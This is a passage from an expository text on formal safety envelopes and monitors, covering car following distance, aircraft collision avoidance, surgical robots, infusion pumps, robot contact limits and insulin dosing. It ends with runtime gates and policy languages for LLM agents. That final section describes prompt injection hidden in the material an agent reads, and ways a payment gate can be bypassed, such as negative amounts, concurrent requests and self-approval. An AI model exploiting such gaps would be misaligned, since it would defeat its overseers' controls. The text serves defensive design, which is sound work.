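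They propose that regulators set the parameters, since the values determine what one road user may assume about another. The values could differ between wet and dry roads, or human and computer drivers. A computer that responds in half a second needs only 39 metres in the second case. Engineers can measure how often cars brake harder than 8 m/s², but society has to decide how often it is acceptable for the assumption to fail, weighing collisions against road capacity.

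### Collision avoidance in the air

The US Federal Aviation Administration has applied the same idea of an envelope to a more complicated system, ACAS X, which it designed to succeed the collision-avoidance system on large passenger aircraft. ACAS X gives the pilot vertical instructions, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb". Its designers used an optimiser to compute a huge table of scores from a probabilistic model of encounters, rather than writing a rule for each situation. The scores reflect large penalties for near-collisions and small ones for disturbing the pilot. In flight, the system interpolates between entries in this table.

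A near-collision has an exact definition: two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No system can always prevent one, because two aircraft may already be too close to manoeuvre. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out a *safe region* for each instruction, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who obeys will avoid a near-collision.

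The region for "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" is based on the weakest response that still counts as obeying. In that response, the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of g, the acceleration due to gravity, until it reaches the required rate, and then climbs in a straight line. A pilot who obeys is always on or above this path. So if an intruder stays below or to the side of the danger zone around every point on the path, no permitted response can put it inside the danger zone.

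Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same height and close at 1,000 feet per second. A pilot who reacts at once gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the instruction must come when the intruder is at least 6,050 feet away. A delay of five seconds in level flight adds 5,000 feet. The model also allows for a pilot who accelerates downwards at a third of g during the delay, and then the instruction must come nearly 30 seconds ahead, when the aircraft are about 30,000 feet apart. As with following distance, most of the required distance depends on an assumption about how someone reacts.

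Using KeYmaera, an earlier version of the same theorem prover, the team proved that no near-collision occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region and every later instruction also satisfies its own condition. The proof covers every way of obeying and any length of flight, under several assumptions:

- The system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn.
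- The pilot begins to obey within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least g/4. For a strengthened instruction the figures are three seconds and g/3.

Pilots may have reasons not to follow a collision-avoidance system. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the existing system and air traffic control gave conflicting advice.

### What the proof found in the table

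The safe regions describe what ACAS X should do, but the table might give different instructions. Jeannin and colleagues compared the two at all 648.6 billion points stored in the table. With a pilot delay of three seconds, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3 per cent, were counterexamples, where the table's instruction failed the safety condition although another available instruction passed it. The other 97.7 per cent include points where no instruction passed, so not all of them were safe. The 2.3 per cent is not an accident rate, because the designers placed points more densely where danger is greater and the count doesn't reflect how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

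*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, the longer account by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), gives one counterexample. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal distance closes at 200 feet per second. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft pass 20 seconds later with 560 feet between them vertically. However, the table's instruction is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once and no later correction follows, the instruction causes a near-collision, because the aircraft levels off about 70 feet above its starting height and the intruder passes about 30 feet above it.

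The ACAS X developers had found this behaviour independently in simulations and were already working on a correction. In a similar case from the 2015 comparison, an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet was a major cause, and the developers began improving that part of the system. In other counterexamples, the system issued no warning. In one of these, the intruder was 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, descending at 3,000 feet per minute.

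Many of the counterexamples were false alarms. The first safe regions required an instruction to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X often starts with a mild instruction and strengthens it if necessary. The 2016 analysis added a weaker condition, *safeable*, which an instruction meets if a later one can still prevent a near-collision. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining cases are more worrying because a later instruction may not be able to prevent a near-collision.

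The comparison tested the table very thoroughly, but Jeannin and colleagues state that it did not verify it. It covered only the stored points, and the aircraft spends nearly all its time between them. The guarantee therefore applies to the safe regions, not to ACAS X as a whole. One of the team's proposals was to check each instruction in flight and replace any that fell outside its safe region. The regions would then serve as a runtime monitor, and the table could remain unverified.

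Later work relaxed the assumption of straight flight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre. They proved conditions under which the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. They still had to limit the intruder's acceleration, because an aircraft cannot escape a pursuer that is strictly more manoeuvrable. The mathematical work is also beginning to require less human effort. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the effort behind the original proof at hundreds of hours and presents a method that derives an explicit safe region automatically. But automation does not remove the assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the original theorem as a case study,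 still describes the models as safe under assumptions such as the pilot's reaction time.

### Virtual walls for surgical tools and drones

An envelope can also be a fixed region of space. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm for a Surgical Robot*, analysed a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot hold the same tool. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out the permitted volume with flat virtual walls. During the operation, the robot resists movement towards them. The full specification requires the tool tip p to satisfy (p − r) · n ≥ 0 for every wall, where r is a point on the wall and n is the unit vector perpendicular to the wall that points to its permitted side.

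An earlier version of the robot kept the tool inside the walls but slowed it in every direction near them, even when the surgeon was moving it away. The developers therefore wrote a new rule that removed only the part of the movement directed at a wall, removing more of it as the tool came closer and all of it at the wall. Kouskoulas and colleagues proved this safe for a single wall if the robot reacts instantly. The real controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to react. A tool moving at 100 mm/s travels 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a thin slowing zone before the robot responded. Kouskoulas and colleagues redesigned the algorithm to predict the tool's path over the next cycle and slow the tool in advance.

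The predictive version was safe for one wall, but the proof failed for several. The failure showed that where two walls meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the tool through the other. Suppose the walls meet at 45 degrees and the tool slides along the first at 10 mm/s until it reaches the corner. The correction for the second wall removes the tool's motion toward that wall, so the tool slides along the second wall and passes through the first at 5 mm/s. The developers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but did not know its practical effect.

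The repaired algorithm multiplies the tool's whole velocity by a factor between 0 and 1 whenever its path would cross a wall. This shortens the movement without changing its direction, so keeping the tool from crossing one wall cannot push it through another. The new proof covers any number of flat walls at any angles and has 156,024 steps, which a laptop checks in 70 minutes. The proof applies to the algorithm's design, not its code, and simplifies the relation between the surgeon's force and the tool's speed. It also takes the walls' positions as given, so if the surgeon places a wall on the wrong side of a nerve, the tool can cut the nerve while satisfying the specification.

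A *geofence* is a boundary of the same kind drawn on a map, for example to keep a drone away from an airport. Like the car, the drone needs room to stop. At 15 m/s, with a one-second delay and a deceleration of 3 m/s², it must begin to respond at least 52.5 metres before the boundary, plus an allowance for wind and errors in its measured position. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its envelope must leave room to turn. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 71 metres. The guarantee also depends on the map, since a drone that obeys an outdated boundary may still fly into restricted airspace.

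### Considerate driving and the ambulance

"Drive considerately" concerns the same positions, distances and speeds as a rule on following distance, but it has no agreed limits. A car that travels at 40 km/h on an otherwise empty motorway can keep every distance that RSS requires and still infuriate the driver behind. Better sensors would not settle whether the driving was inconsiderate, because people would first have to agree on what to calculate. With following distance, they can accept the formula and argue only about its parameters.

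RSS already contains some judgements of this kind. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS requires both to brake, but the one driving the wrong way must brake harder. The laws of motion determine how much braking is enough but not how the drivers should share it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject the rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust. That rule would be easy to formalise, but in most societies a car following it would block traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what each society accepts.

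"Do not block an ambulance" is less precise than it looks. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, and the car can clear the way only by crossing the stop line. People would have to agree whether it should, whether a two-second delay counts as blocking, and whether the duty begins when the siren becomes audible or when the ambulance is close. An engineer could replace the requirement with "leave a lane three metres wide whenever an emergency vehicle with its siren on is within 100 metres". A monitor could check that, given sensors that recognise the vehicle and its siren. But no car can satisfy the rule on a street without three metres to spare, and a car parked across the hospital entrance satisfies it if it leaves three metres clear on the road.

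## Limits on dose, force and energy

A pump can measure how much drug it has delivered, and a robot can measure how hard it is pressing on someone's arm. Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance from the laws of motion, but they need studies of people to learn how much painkiller is too much or how much pressure hurts. Thresholds for dose, force and energy therefore come from biology and differ from person to person.

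### A rolling dose limit

A patient-controlled pain pump gives a small dose when the patient presses a button. The settings here are illustrative, not clinical advice. Each permitted press delivers 1 mg. Further presses then have no effect for 10 minutes, a period called the *lockout*. The total may not exceed 5 mg in any 60 minutes.

If dose number i has size d_i and comes at minute t_i, the two conditions are:

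- Lockout: t_(i+1) − t_i ≥ 10 for every i.
- Hourly limit: at every time t, the doses d_i with t − 60 < t_i ≤ t add up to at most 5 mg.

Under the lockout alone, a patient who presses as often as allowed would get doses at minutes 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, a total of 6 mg within the hour. This exceeds the hourly limit, so the pump must refuse the press at minute 50 and wait until minute 60, when the first dose leaves the one-hour window.

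The hourly limit has to use a rolling window. A counter that reset at each clock hour would allow five doses from 10:10 to 10:50 and a sixth at 11:00. With a rolling window and equal doses, the monitor needs to store only the last five dose times. It permits a press if the latest dose was at least 10 minutes ago and the fifth-latest at least 60 minutes ago. Because the monitor can refuse any press, it can always enforce both conditions.

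### The background flow

Many pain pumps also deliver a slow background flow. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) describes a mock pump of this kind. The university wrote the document for researchers because manufacturers keep their own requirements confidential. One rule says that the pump must refuse a requested dose that would take the total for a set period over a hard limit.

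In *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024) translated these requirements into a logic for events and changing quantities, and found an overdose using an automated reasoner. The pump checked the total when someone requested a dose, but no rule stopped the background flow from carrying the total over the limit afterwards. In one simulated run, the patient made requests at minutes 100, 140 and 180, and the total passed the limit at minute 295. The specification's writers confirmed that they had left the rule out by accident.

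The same gap would appear in the illustrative pump with a background flow of 1.5 mg an hour. Suppose the patient presses at minutes 0, 10, 20 and 30 after the pump starts. The fourth dose brings the total to 4.75 mg, so the pump permits it. Nobody presses again, but the background flow takes the total past 5 mg after minute 40 and to almost 5.5 mg by minute 60. To prevent this, the pump must reserve 1.5 mg for the coming hour's background flow before it permits a press, just as a car's envelope must include its braking distance. With that reserve, the pump can allow three presses an hour.

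After Vašíček and colleagues added the missing rule, the same search found no overdose. They note that this does not prove that none exists, because they searched only certain sequences of events.

### A patient harmed within the limits

Even a complete dose limit does not protect every patient. The illustrative pump without a background flow may deliver 5 mg an hour for days. In a patient whose body removes half of the drug every two hours, the amount in the body levels off at about 14 mg. In a patient whose poor kidney function lengthens this to six hours, it levels off at about 43 mg. The pump's log would look the same for both patients, and every condition would hold.

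*PCA-induced respiratory depression simulating stroke following endoluminal repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm* (Ahmad, Riley and Sieunarine, 2007) describes a 78-year-old woman whose pump gave 20 micrograms of the opioid fentanyl per press, with a five-minute lockout and no background flow. She received 600 micrograms, or 30 doses, in the 16 hours after her operation. The lockout alone would have permitted about 190 doses in that time. The next morning she was so hard to rouse that her doctors suspected a stroke.

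Her breathing rate was 12 a minute and her blood oxygen was 98 per cent, so an alarm set on either might well have stayed silent. But the carbon dioxide in her blood was about twice the normal level, which showed that she was not breathing deeply enough. She was given a drug that reverses opioids and two days of breathing support, and recovered completely. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the episode to undiagnosed sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They say that reduced kidney function probably contributed, and describe her total dose as not unusual. The case shows that a patient can come to harm far inside the limits, though a single case cannot show how often this happens.

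A lower limit would protect such patients. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* advises cutting the dose by 50 to 67 per cent for children with severe sleep apnoea. That would reduce a 5 mg limit to between 1.7 and 2.5 mg. However, *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain* reports that patients who are used to opioids need significantly more than others after surgery, so one low limit for everyone would leave some of them in pain. Hospitals can keep the formula and set the number for each patient, but that depends on knowing the patient's condition, and the woman in the case report received her diagnosis seven months later.

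### Which pump requirements researchers could verify

A pump must meet many requirements besides a dose limit. The Generic Infusion Pump project, a collaboration between the University of Pennsylvania and the US Food and Drug Administration, published a hazard analysis and a list of informal requirements in *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0* (2009). Kim and colleagues later sorted the 97 safety requirements for patient-controlled pain pumps by what they could do with each.

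| Result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formalised and verified on the model | 20 | No extra dose during the self-test at power-on |
| Possible to formalise, but the model lacked the detail | 23 | If a fault suspends the infusion, stop without completing the current pump stroke |
| Not formalised, left to testing of the finished pump | 31 | The flow rate of the extra dose can be programmed |
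| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Breaks in the flow at low rates should be "minimal" |

The model satisfied all 20 formalised requirements, but Kim and colleagues first had to adjust the model and reinterpret some of the requirements. One requirement limits the self-test to t seconds. The model did not include the steps of the test, so the researchers checked instead that the pump raises an alarm if the test overruns. Another requires an alarm when the calculated volume in the drug reservoir falls to a set level. The model left out the calculation, so the proof covers only the step from a "reservoir empty" signal to the alarm. If the pump miscalculates the volume, the alarm may never sound even though the verified property holds.

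Some of the 77 requirements outside the proof can still be stated exactly. "Each log entry carries a date and time" is exact, but Kim and colleagues left it to testing because it concerns the implementation. Only the requirements in the last group in the table are unclear in meaning, and a number would make some of them exact. For instance, engineers could replace "minimal" with "no break longer than 20 seconds" if clinical evidence supported that figure.

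*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) made a similar selection. It formalised 121 requirements for a lung ventilator, concentrating on the ventilator's functions and controller. The source document also listed 107 requirements for the screen interface, the largest group.

### Hard and soft limits in hospitals

Many hospitals use "smart" pumps, which compare the programmed rate with limits stored for each drug. As *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains, a clinician can override a *soft* limit by confirming the entry but cannot override a *hard* one. A hard limit works like the monitors described earlier, while the effect of a soft limit depends on how people respond to the warning.

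*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps produced about one alert for every three infusions. Staff overrode 92.9 per cent of soft-limit alerts and 97.8 per cent of alerts about large changes in rate. Hard limits accounted for 68 per cent of the cases in which staff changed the settings after an alert, but this share is somewhat inflated because the study counted every hard-limit alert as a change in settings. The data also could not show whether the original settings would have hurt anyone, or whether the overrides were mistakes. All seven researchers worked for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

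Newborns are at particularly high risk of overdose from infusion errors. The study *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* notes that smart pumps can add protection by double-checking what the nurse enters, but only if the stored limits suit newborns and staff use the pumps as intended.

Staff can also bypass the limits by running the pump in a basic mode that does not use the stored list. They did this for about 4 per cent of the infusions that Souza and colleagues analysed and for 11 to 16 per cent of those in the newborn study. Nurses in the newborn unit explained that the list lacked many of the fluids they used. Complete mediation, the condition that every action passes through the check, failed there because the specification did not cover routine work.

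A limit also cannot catch a wrong dose that lies within the permitted range. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* cites a hospital survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The survey's researchers estimated that smart pumps without a link to the prescription system would have prevented only one of these errors. If the prescription is 2 mg and the nurse enters 4 mg, a limit of 5 mg has no effect. To catch the error, the pump would need the prescription, and the requirement would change from "at most 5 mg" to "the prescribed amount".

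### Contact limits for robots

Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence, so they may touch or trap someone. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits for such contact, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the general safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated its requirements for collaborative work. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, ISO/TS 15066 rules out even slight injuries and any stress on the body beyond the onset of pain. It limits force and pressure at 29 places on the body.

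"The force on the forearm never exceeds F" is a safety property in the strict sense, but a robot may be unable to stop quickly enough once a collision begins. Engineers can instead convert the force limit into a limit on energy, and then on speed. If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness k, it has absorbed F²/(2k) of energy when the force reaches F. The energy available in the collision is ½μv², where v is the closing speed. For a robot of moving mass m₁ and a body part of mass m₂, μ is m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). The force therefore stays within the limit if

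v ≤ F / √(μk).

For example, if the contact force on a 40 kg torso with a stiffness of 25,000 N/m is limited to 280 N, the torso may absorb about 1.6 joules, and a robot arm with a moving mass of 10 kg may move at no more than 0.63 m/s. If the torso is twice as stiff, the safe speed falls to 0.44 m/s. The robot can enforce a speed limit exactly, but whether this keeps the force within 280 N depends on how accurate the model of the body is.

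Some of the limits came from a pain experiment at the University of Mainz for the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV). According to DGUV, the subjects were 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes how the researchers held each of the 29 body points in a rigid frame and pressed on it with an automatic instrument. Subjects pushed a button when the pressure became painful. The team repeated the measurements in three rounds.

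DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) reports that the values used for standards came from the spread of subjects' pain thresholds. A limit chosen this way is above the pain threshold of some people and below that of others. If it lay at the median, for example, half of the subjects would feel pain before a robot reached it. The limits also use pain as a stand-in for injury, because researchers have little accurate data on what causes slight injuries and cannot easily run experiments that might injure people.

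The limits for collisions rested on weaker evidence than the limits for clamping. The pressure limits from Mainz apply only when a fairly blunt edge of the robot traps part of the body, while the impact limits came from literature surveys, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*. Later studies, described in a DGUV report, tested impacts directly. Researchers used a pendulum and a pressing device on more than 100 people, and the research institute Fraunhofer IFF then calculated new limits for all 29 body parts.

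Fraunhofer IFF (2019) also notes that ISO/TS 15066 permits neither contact with sharp parts nor clamping at high speed, so its limits don't cover a robot holding a knife. The Mainz study included no children or people in poor health, so its limits may not suit a robot that helps frail patients dress.

The choice of which quantity to limit is also uncertain. KAN (2014), a German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, reported that a study had found no physical variable that gives useful general limits for every kind of strain and every part of the body. For many strains, nobody knew which variables mattered most. KAN also objected to grading injuries by pain, which is an effect, and preferred the physical stress that causes it. Even if a robot stays below a force limit, force may not be the measurement that best predicts harm.

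### Automated insulin dosing

A limit on the dose alone does not make insulin delivery safe, because too little insulin is also dangerous for people with type 1 diabetes, who produce none of their own. An automated system measures glucose under the skin, usually every few minutes, and adjusts an insulin pump. Its requirements usually concern glucose levels, which also depend on meals and on how strongly the body responds to insulin.

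*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) writes the requirements as limits on total time. Over 24 hours, glucose must be:

- below 70 mg/dL for less than 4 per cent of the time;
- above 180 mg/dL for less than 25 per cent of the time;
- between these values for at least 70 per cent of the time.

With a reading every five minutes, a day has 288 readings, so at most 11 may be low. A monitor can sometimes give a result before the day ends. It can report a violation at the twelfth low reading, and if there are no low readings in the first 23 hours and 5 minutes, it can report that the first condition is met, because only 11 readings remain. The third condition follows from the other two, because less than 4 per cent below the range and less than 25 per cent above it leaves more than 71 per cent within it.

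These formulas limit how long glucose is low but not how low it falls. A patient could spend 55 minutes at 30 mg/dL, a level that can cause unconsciousness, and still satisfy all three. Preventing this would require another condition, such as a ban on any reading below a second threshold. The experiment in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* used 100 simulated traces with different meals and insulin doses to test whether the monitor could track the conditions. It did not prove that a controller meets them.

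Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, present such a proof. Their requirement is stricter, because glucose must stay inside the safe range at all times. Their model describes the rate at which glucose changes as

dG/dt = −S·G − X·(G + G_b) + D.

Here G_b is the patient's resting glucose level and G is the current distance from it. S is how strongly the body itself pulls glucose back to the resting level, X is the current effect of insulin, and D is the glucose arriving from meals. Two further equations describe how insulin travels from the pump to where it acts. The controller raises the insulin rate as glucose climbs and cuts it to zero when glucose is low enough.

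The pump cannot take insulin back, so keeping glucose above the lower edge of the range requires a condition on the patient's body. Suppose the resting level is 110 mg/dL and the lower edge is 70. With the average value of S, 0.028 per minute, the body raises glucose at the lower edge by 0.028 × 40, or about 1.1 mg/dL each minute. If insulin already in the body lowers it faster than this, glucose leaves the safe range even though the pump has stopped. Singh and colleagues therefore require that the body raise glucose faster than any remaining insulin could lower it. At the upper edge, insulin must be able to lower glucose faster than the largest meal raises it. If these and four similar conditions hold, glucose stays in range.

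The controller is called "model-free" because it does not need each patient's exact parameters, but the proof still assumes the form of the equations, known ranges for the parameters and a known maximum for D. In the model, D can only add glucose, so the parameter ranges would have to cover anything that lowers glucose, such as exercise.

The proof also needs limits on the error in the estimates of glucose and insulin. Singh and colleagues set these at three standard deviations and assume no error exceeds them. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one in 370 would. With a reading every five minutes, that is about one every 31 hours. One such error would not necessarily push glucose out of range, but the theorem does not cover what happens after it. The team tested the controller on the same model and on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables, but not on patients,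 so the tests do not show whether real bodies stay within the assumed ranges.

### A cap on a quantity and a claim about an outcome

A cap on the dose constrains only the pump, whereas a guarantee about the drug's concentration in the blood also requires a model of the body. *Vancomycert* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that the concentration stays within a limit when a neural network proposes the doses. If the concentration is now c and the limit is C, the next dose must never add more than C − c. Each dose must also be given only after the previous dose's contribution has peaked. That contribution then only falls, so the room below the limit can only grow. The proof covers any number of doses, but it treats the body as a single well-mixed container and assumes that the controller has the correct value of c.

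A guarantee that the patient keeps breathing adequately also requires people to agree on what counts as a failure. *Nocturnal respiratory abnormalities among ward-level postoperative patients* compares a study that found slow breathing in 41 per cent of surgical patients on opioids with one that found it in 1.4 per cent. The first counted fewer than 10 breaths a minute as slow and the second fewer than 6. The studies covered different patients, so the cut-offs may not explain the whole difference.

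Outcomes also have causes that the machine does not control. If a nurse injects a second opioid by hand, the pain pump still stays under its dose cap, but the patient may stop breathing. A pain pump can always stay under its cap by delivering nothing, but an insulin pump that delivers nothing lets glucose rise. If the insulin pump has already delivered too much, stopping may not keep glucose in the safe range.

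## Order of actions, deadlines and resource limits

An AI agent that works through software leaves a more exact record than a pump or a robot arm. Such an agent is usually a language model that can call *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as reading a file, sending an email or making a payment. Each call has a name, a time and arguments, such as the amount to pay, so checking whether the agent tried to pay $180 requires no sensor or model of the human body. This makes it easier to write exact rules about which calls may happen, in what order and how often.

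### Four operators for time

Temporal logic adds operators to ordinary logic so that a formula can refer to different moments in a trace. The rules in this section need only four of these operators.

| Operator | When it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p is true now and at every later moment | Always, the account balance is at least zero |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later moment | Eventually, the agent pays the supplier |
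| p before q | q does not happen until p has happened | A manager approves the order before the agent places it |
| within t, p | p is true at some moment in the next t units of time | Within 30 days, the agent pays the invoice |

The operators can be combined. "Always, if an invoice arrives, the agent eventually pays it" is written □(invoice → ◇paid), where □ stands for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". This is a liveness property, and replacing "eventually" with "within 30 days" makes it possible to detect a violation from a log.

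The rule "approval before payment" is weaker than it looks. One approval in January satisfies it for every later payment, including a June payment to someone the manager never approved. The formula should therefore name the recipient, as in "a manager approves r before the agent pays r". If each payment needs its own approval, the formula must also require that payments to r never outnumber approvals of r.

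Durations also need a counting convention. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring ROS2*, describe FRET, a NASA tool that translates requirements written in restricted English into temporal logic. In their quadcopter example, if a motor's current stays above a threshold for 10 seconds in high wind, it must fall back below the threshold within 10 seconds. With one reading per second, FRET counts "for 10 seconds" as 11 consecutive high readings, because 11 readings span 10 seconds. Other programs then turn the formula into a monitor that reports violations but does not prevent them.

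### A few templates cover most specifications

Temporal formulas soon become hard to read. Suppose a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. Stating this in standard temporal logic takes a formula with many nested parts. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) offered engineers ready-made templates and tested whether they matched the specifications people write.

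They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering fields such as communication protocols, avionics and databases. Of these, 511, or 92 per cent, fitted one of eight templates. Three templates accounted for about 80 per cent of the sample:

- *Response*, "whenever P happens, Q follows": 245 specifications.
- *Universality*, "P is always true": 119.
- *Absence*, "P never happens": 85.

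*Precedence*, which corresponds to "before", accounted for another 26.

The survey shows that requirements are usually simple once someone has formalised them. It does not show that most requirements can be formalised, because people had already written almost all the properties in the sample for verification tools. The three researchers, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications, but the same three templates were also the most common among the other 251. About ten specifications contained clear errors, such as a formula that did not match its description.

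Response rules are the most common template and also the hardest to enforce, because without a deadline they are liveness properties, which a monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions.

*Agentproof* (2026) found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. All 15 of its safety policies for AI agents fitted seven simple forms, most often "if this happens, that must follow". One research group chose all 15 policies, and *Agentproof* acknowledges that they are not a full survey of what real deployments need.

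### A purchasing agent with three rules

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers from one bank account. The agent requests a payment of amount a to recipient r, and a small program, the *gate*, releases or refuses it. The gate applies three rules:

- *Payment cap*: every payment it releases satisfies 0 < a ≤ $200.
- *Daily cap*: the payments it has released in the last 24 hours always add up to at most $1,000.
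- *Approval*: for every recipient r, a human approves r before the gate releases any payment to r.

Let T be the total released in the last 24 hours. The gate releases a payment only if T + a ≤ 1,000 and the other two rules hold. An invariant argument then shows that T never exceeds 1,000:

1. At the start, T is 0.
2. If the gate releases a payment, the new total is T + a, which is at most 1,000.
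3. If the gate refuses a payment, T does not change.
4. If the model outputs anything other than a payment request, no money moves.
5. As time passes, old payments drop out of the 24-hour window, so T can only fall.

The company therefore cannot lose more than $1,000 in any 24 hours through the agent's payments, even if the model misreads every invoice or an attacker controls it completely.

The proof depends on details of the gate. Without the condition 0 < a, the agent could request a payment of −$500, which would lower the recorded total and allow another $500 of spending. The gate must also handle one request at a time. If two requests for $200 arrive together when T is 800, and the gate checks both before recording either, it releases both and the total reaches $1,200. Approvals must come from a channel that the agent cannot use, or the agent could approve its own recipients.

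All money leaving the account must also pass through the gate. If the agent spends $50 on a trial subscription and the seller later collects $300 by direct debit, the $300 bypasses the gate. The company would have to block direct debits for the daily cap to limit its total loss. Even then, the agent could lose $30,000 in 30 days, so the company may want a monthly cap as well.

A similar counter can limit other resources, such as tool calls, disk space or hours of rented computing. The size of a payment is known before the gate releases it, but the running time of a computing job may not be known in advance. If five hours remain in the budget and a job could take eight, the gate must block the job or stop it after five hours. The pain pump solves a similar problem by reserving part of its hourly limit for the background flow.

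### An invoice that breaks no rule

The agent has already paid out $400 one day when it receives a $180 invoice from a stationery supplier that a manager approved in March. The invoice is for toner that nobody ordered and the supplier never delivered. The payment satisfies the company's rules because it is under $200, the day's total of $580 is under $1,000, and the recipient is approved. The gate therefore releases the money, and the company is defrauded.

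The company could add a rule that every payment must match a purchase order and a delivery record for the same goods. The gate can check this, and the rule would have stopped the toner invoice. But it would not stop a supplier who delivers refilled cartridges as new, or whose accomplice in the warehouse records false deliveries. Whether an invoice is fraudulent depends on what the supplier delivered and knew, and the payment request contains neither fact.

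A more precise approval rule can still stop some frauds. If it identifies recipients by bank account number instead of name, the gate will block payment to an impostor who sends an invoice in the supplier's name with different bank details.

### Rule languages for agents

Researchers have built several languages for writing rules like these, and they differ mainly in what information a rule can use. The payment cap needs only the current request, so Cedar, a language for access rules, suits it well. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that each Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a particular user or program on a particular resource, with optional "when" and "unless" conditions. A Cedar rule for the payment cap would forbid the agent to pay when the amount exceeds $200.

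The daily cap also depends on earlier payments, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar, by design, keeps no record of them. Another program would have to keep the running total and supply it with each request. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language in which a rule can also specify what happens next, such as requiring the user to confirm any transaction above a set amount.

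*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has "before" and "after" as built-in operators. In one test, a customer asked a shop's agent to return a camera. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, revealed the order details without first checking who the customer was. Agent-C's rule requires an earlier, successful customer lookup that returned the order's owner.

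In tests on customer-service tasks, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5. Compliance is complete by design, because the system blocks any call that breaks a rule. Blocking did not prevent useful work, as the share of tasks completed within the rules rose slightly, from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.

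"After" rules, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it", remain harder to enforce. Agent-C cannot guarantee that the model will close the file. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks for required actions the model hasn't taken and reports an error if it finds any.

Some rules depend on what influenced an action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have affected each later event. A rule can then block an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. FORGE treats everything the model writes as depending on everything in its conversation so far, so it may block emails that contain no secret.

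That caution may help explain FORGE's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Adding FORGE to a prompt-based defence reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee depends on complete mediation and on the monitor receiving accurate facts. If a database wrongly lists a recipient as approved, the gate in the purchasing example applies its rule correctly and still allows payment to the wrong person.

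A general-purpose assistant needs different rules for different tasks. Sending money is right if the user asked it to refund someone, but wrong if the user asked for an inbox summary. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate language model to write a policy for each task. This model normally sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so a malicious email cannot influence it. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay an amount that matches the invoice data. A fake Acme invoice already in the list could still satisfy all three conditions.

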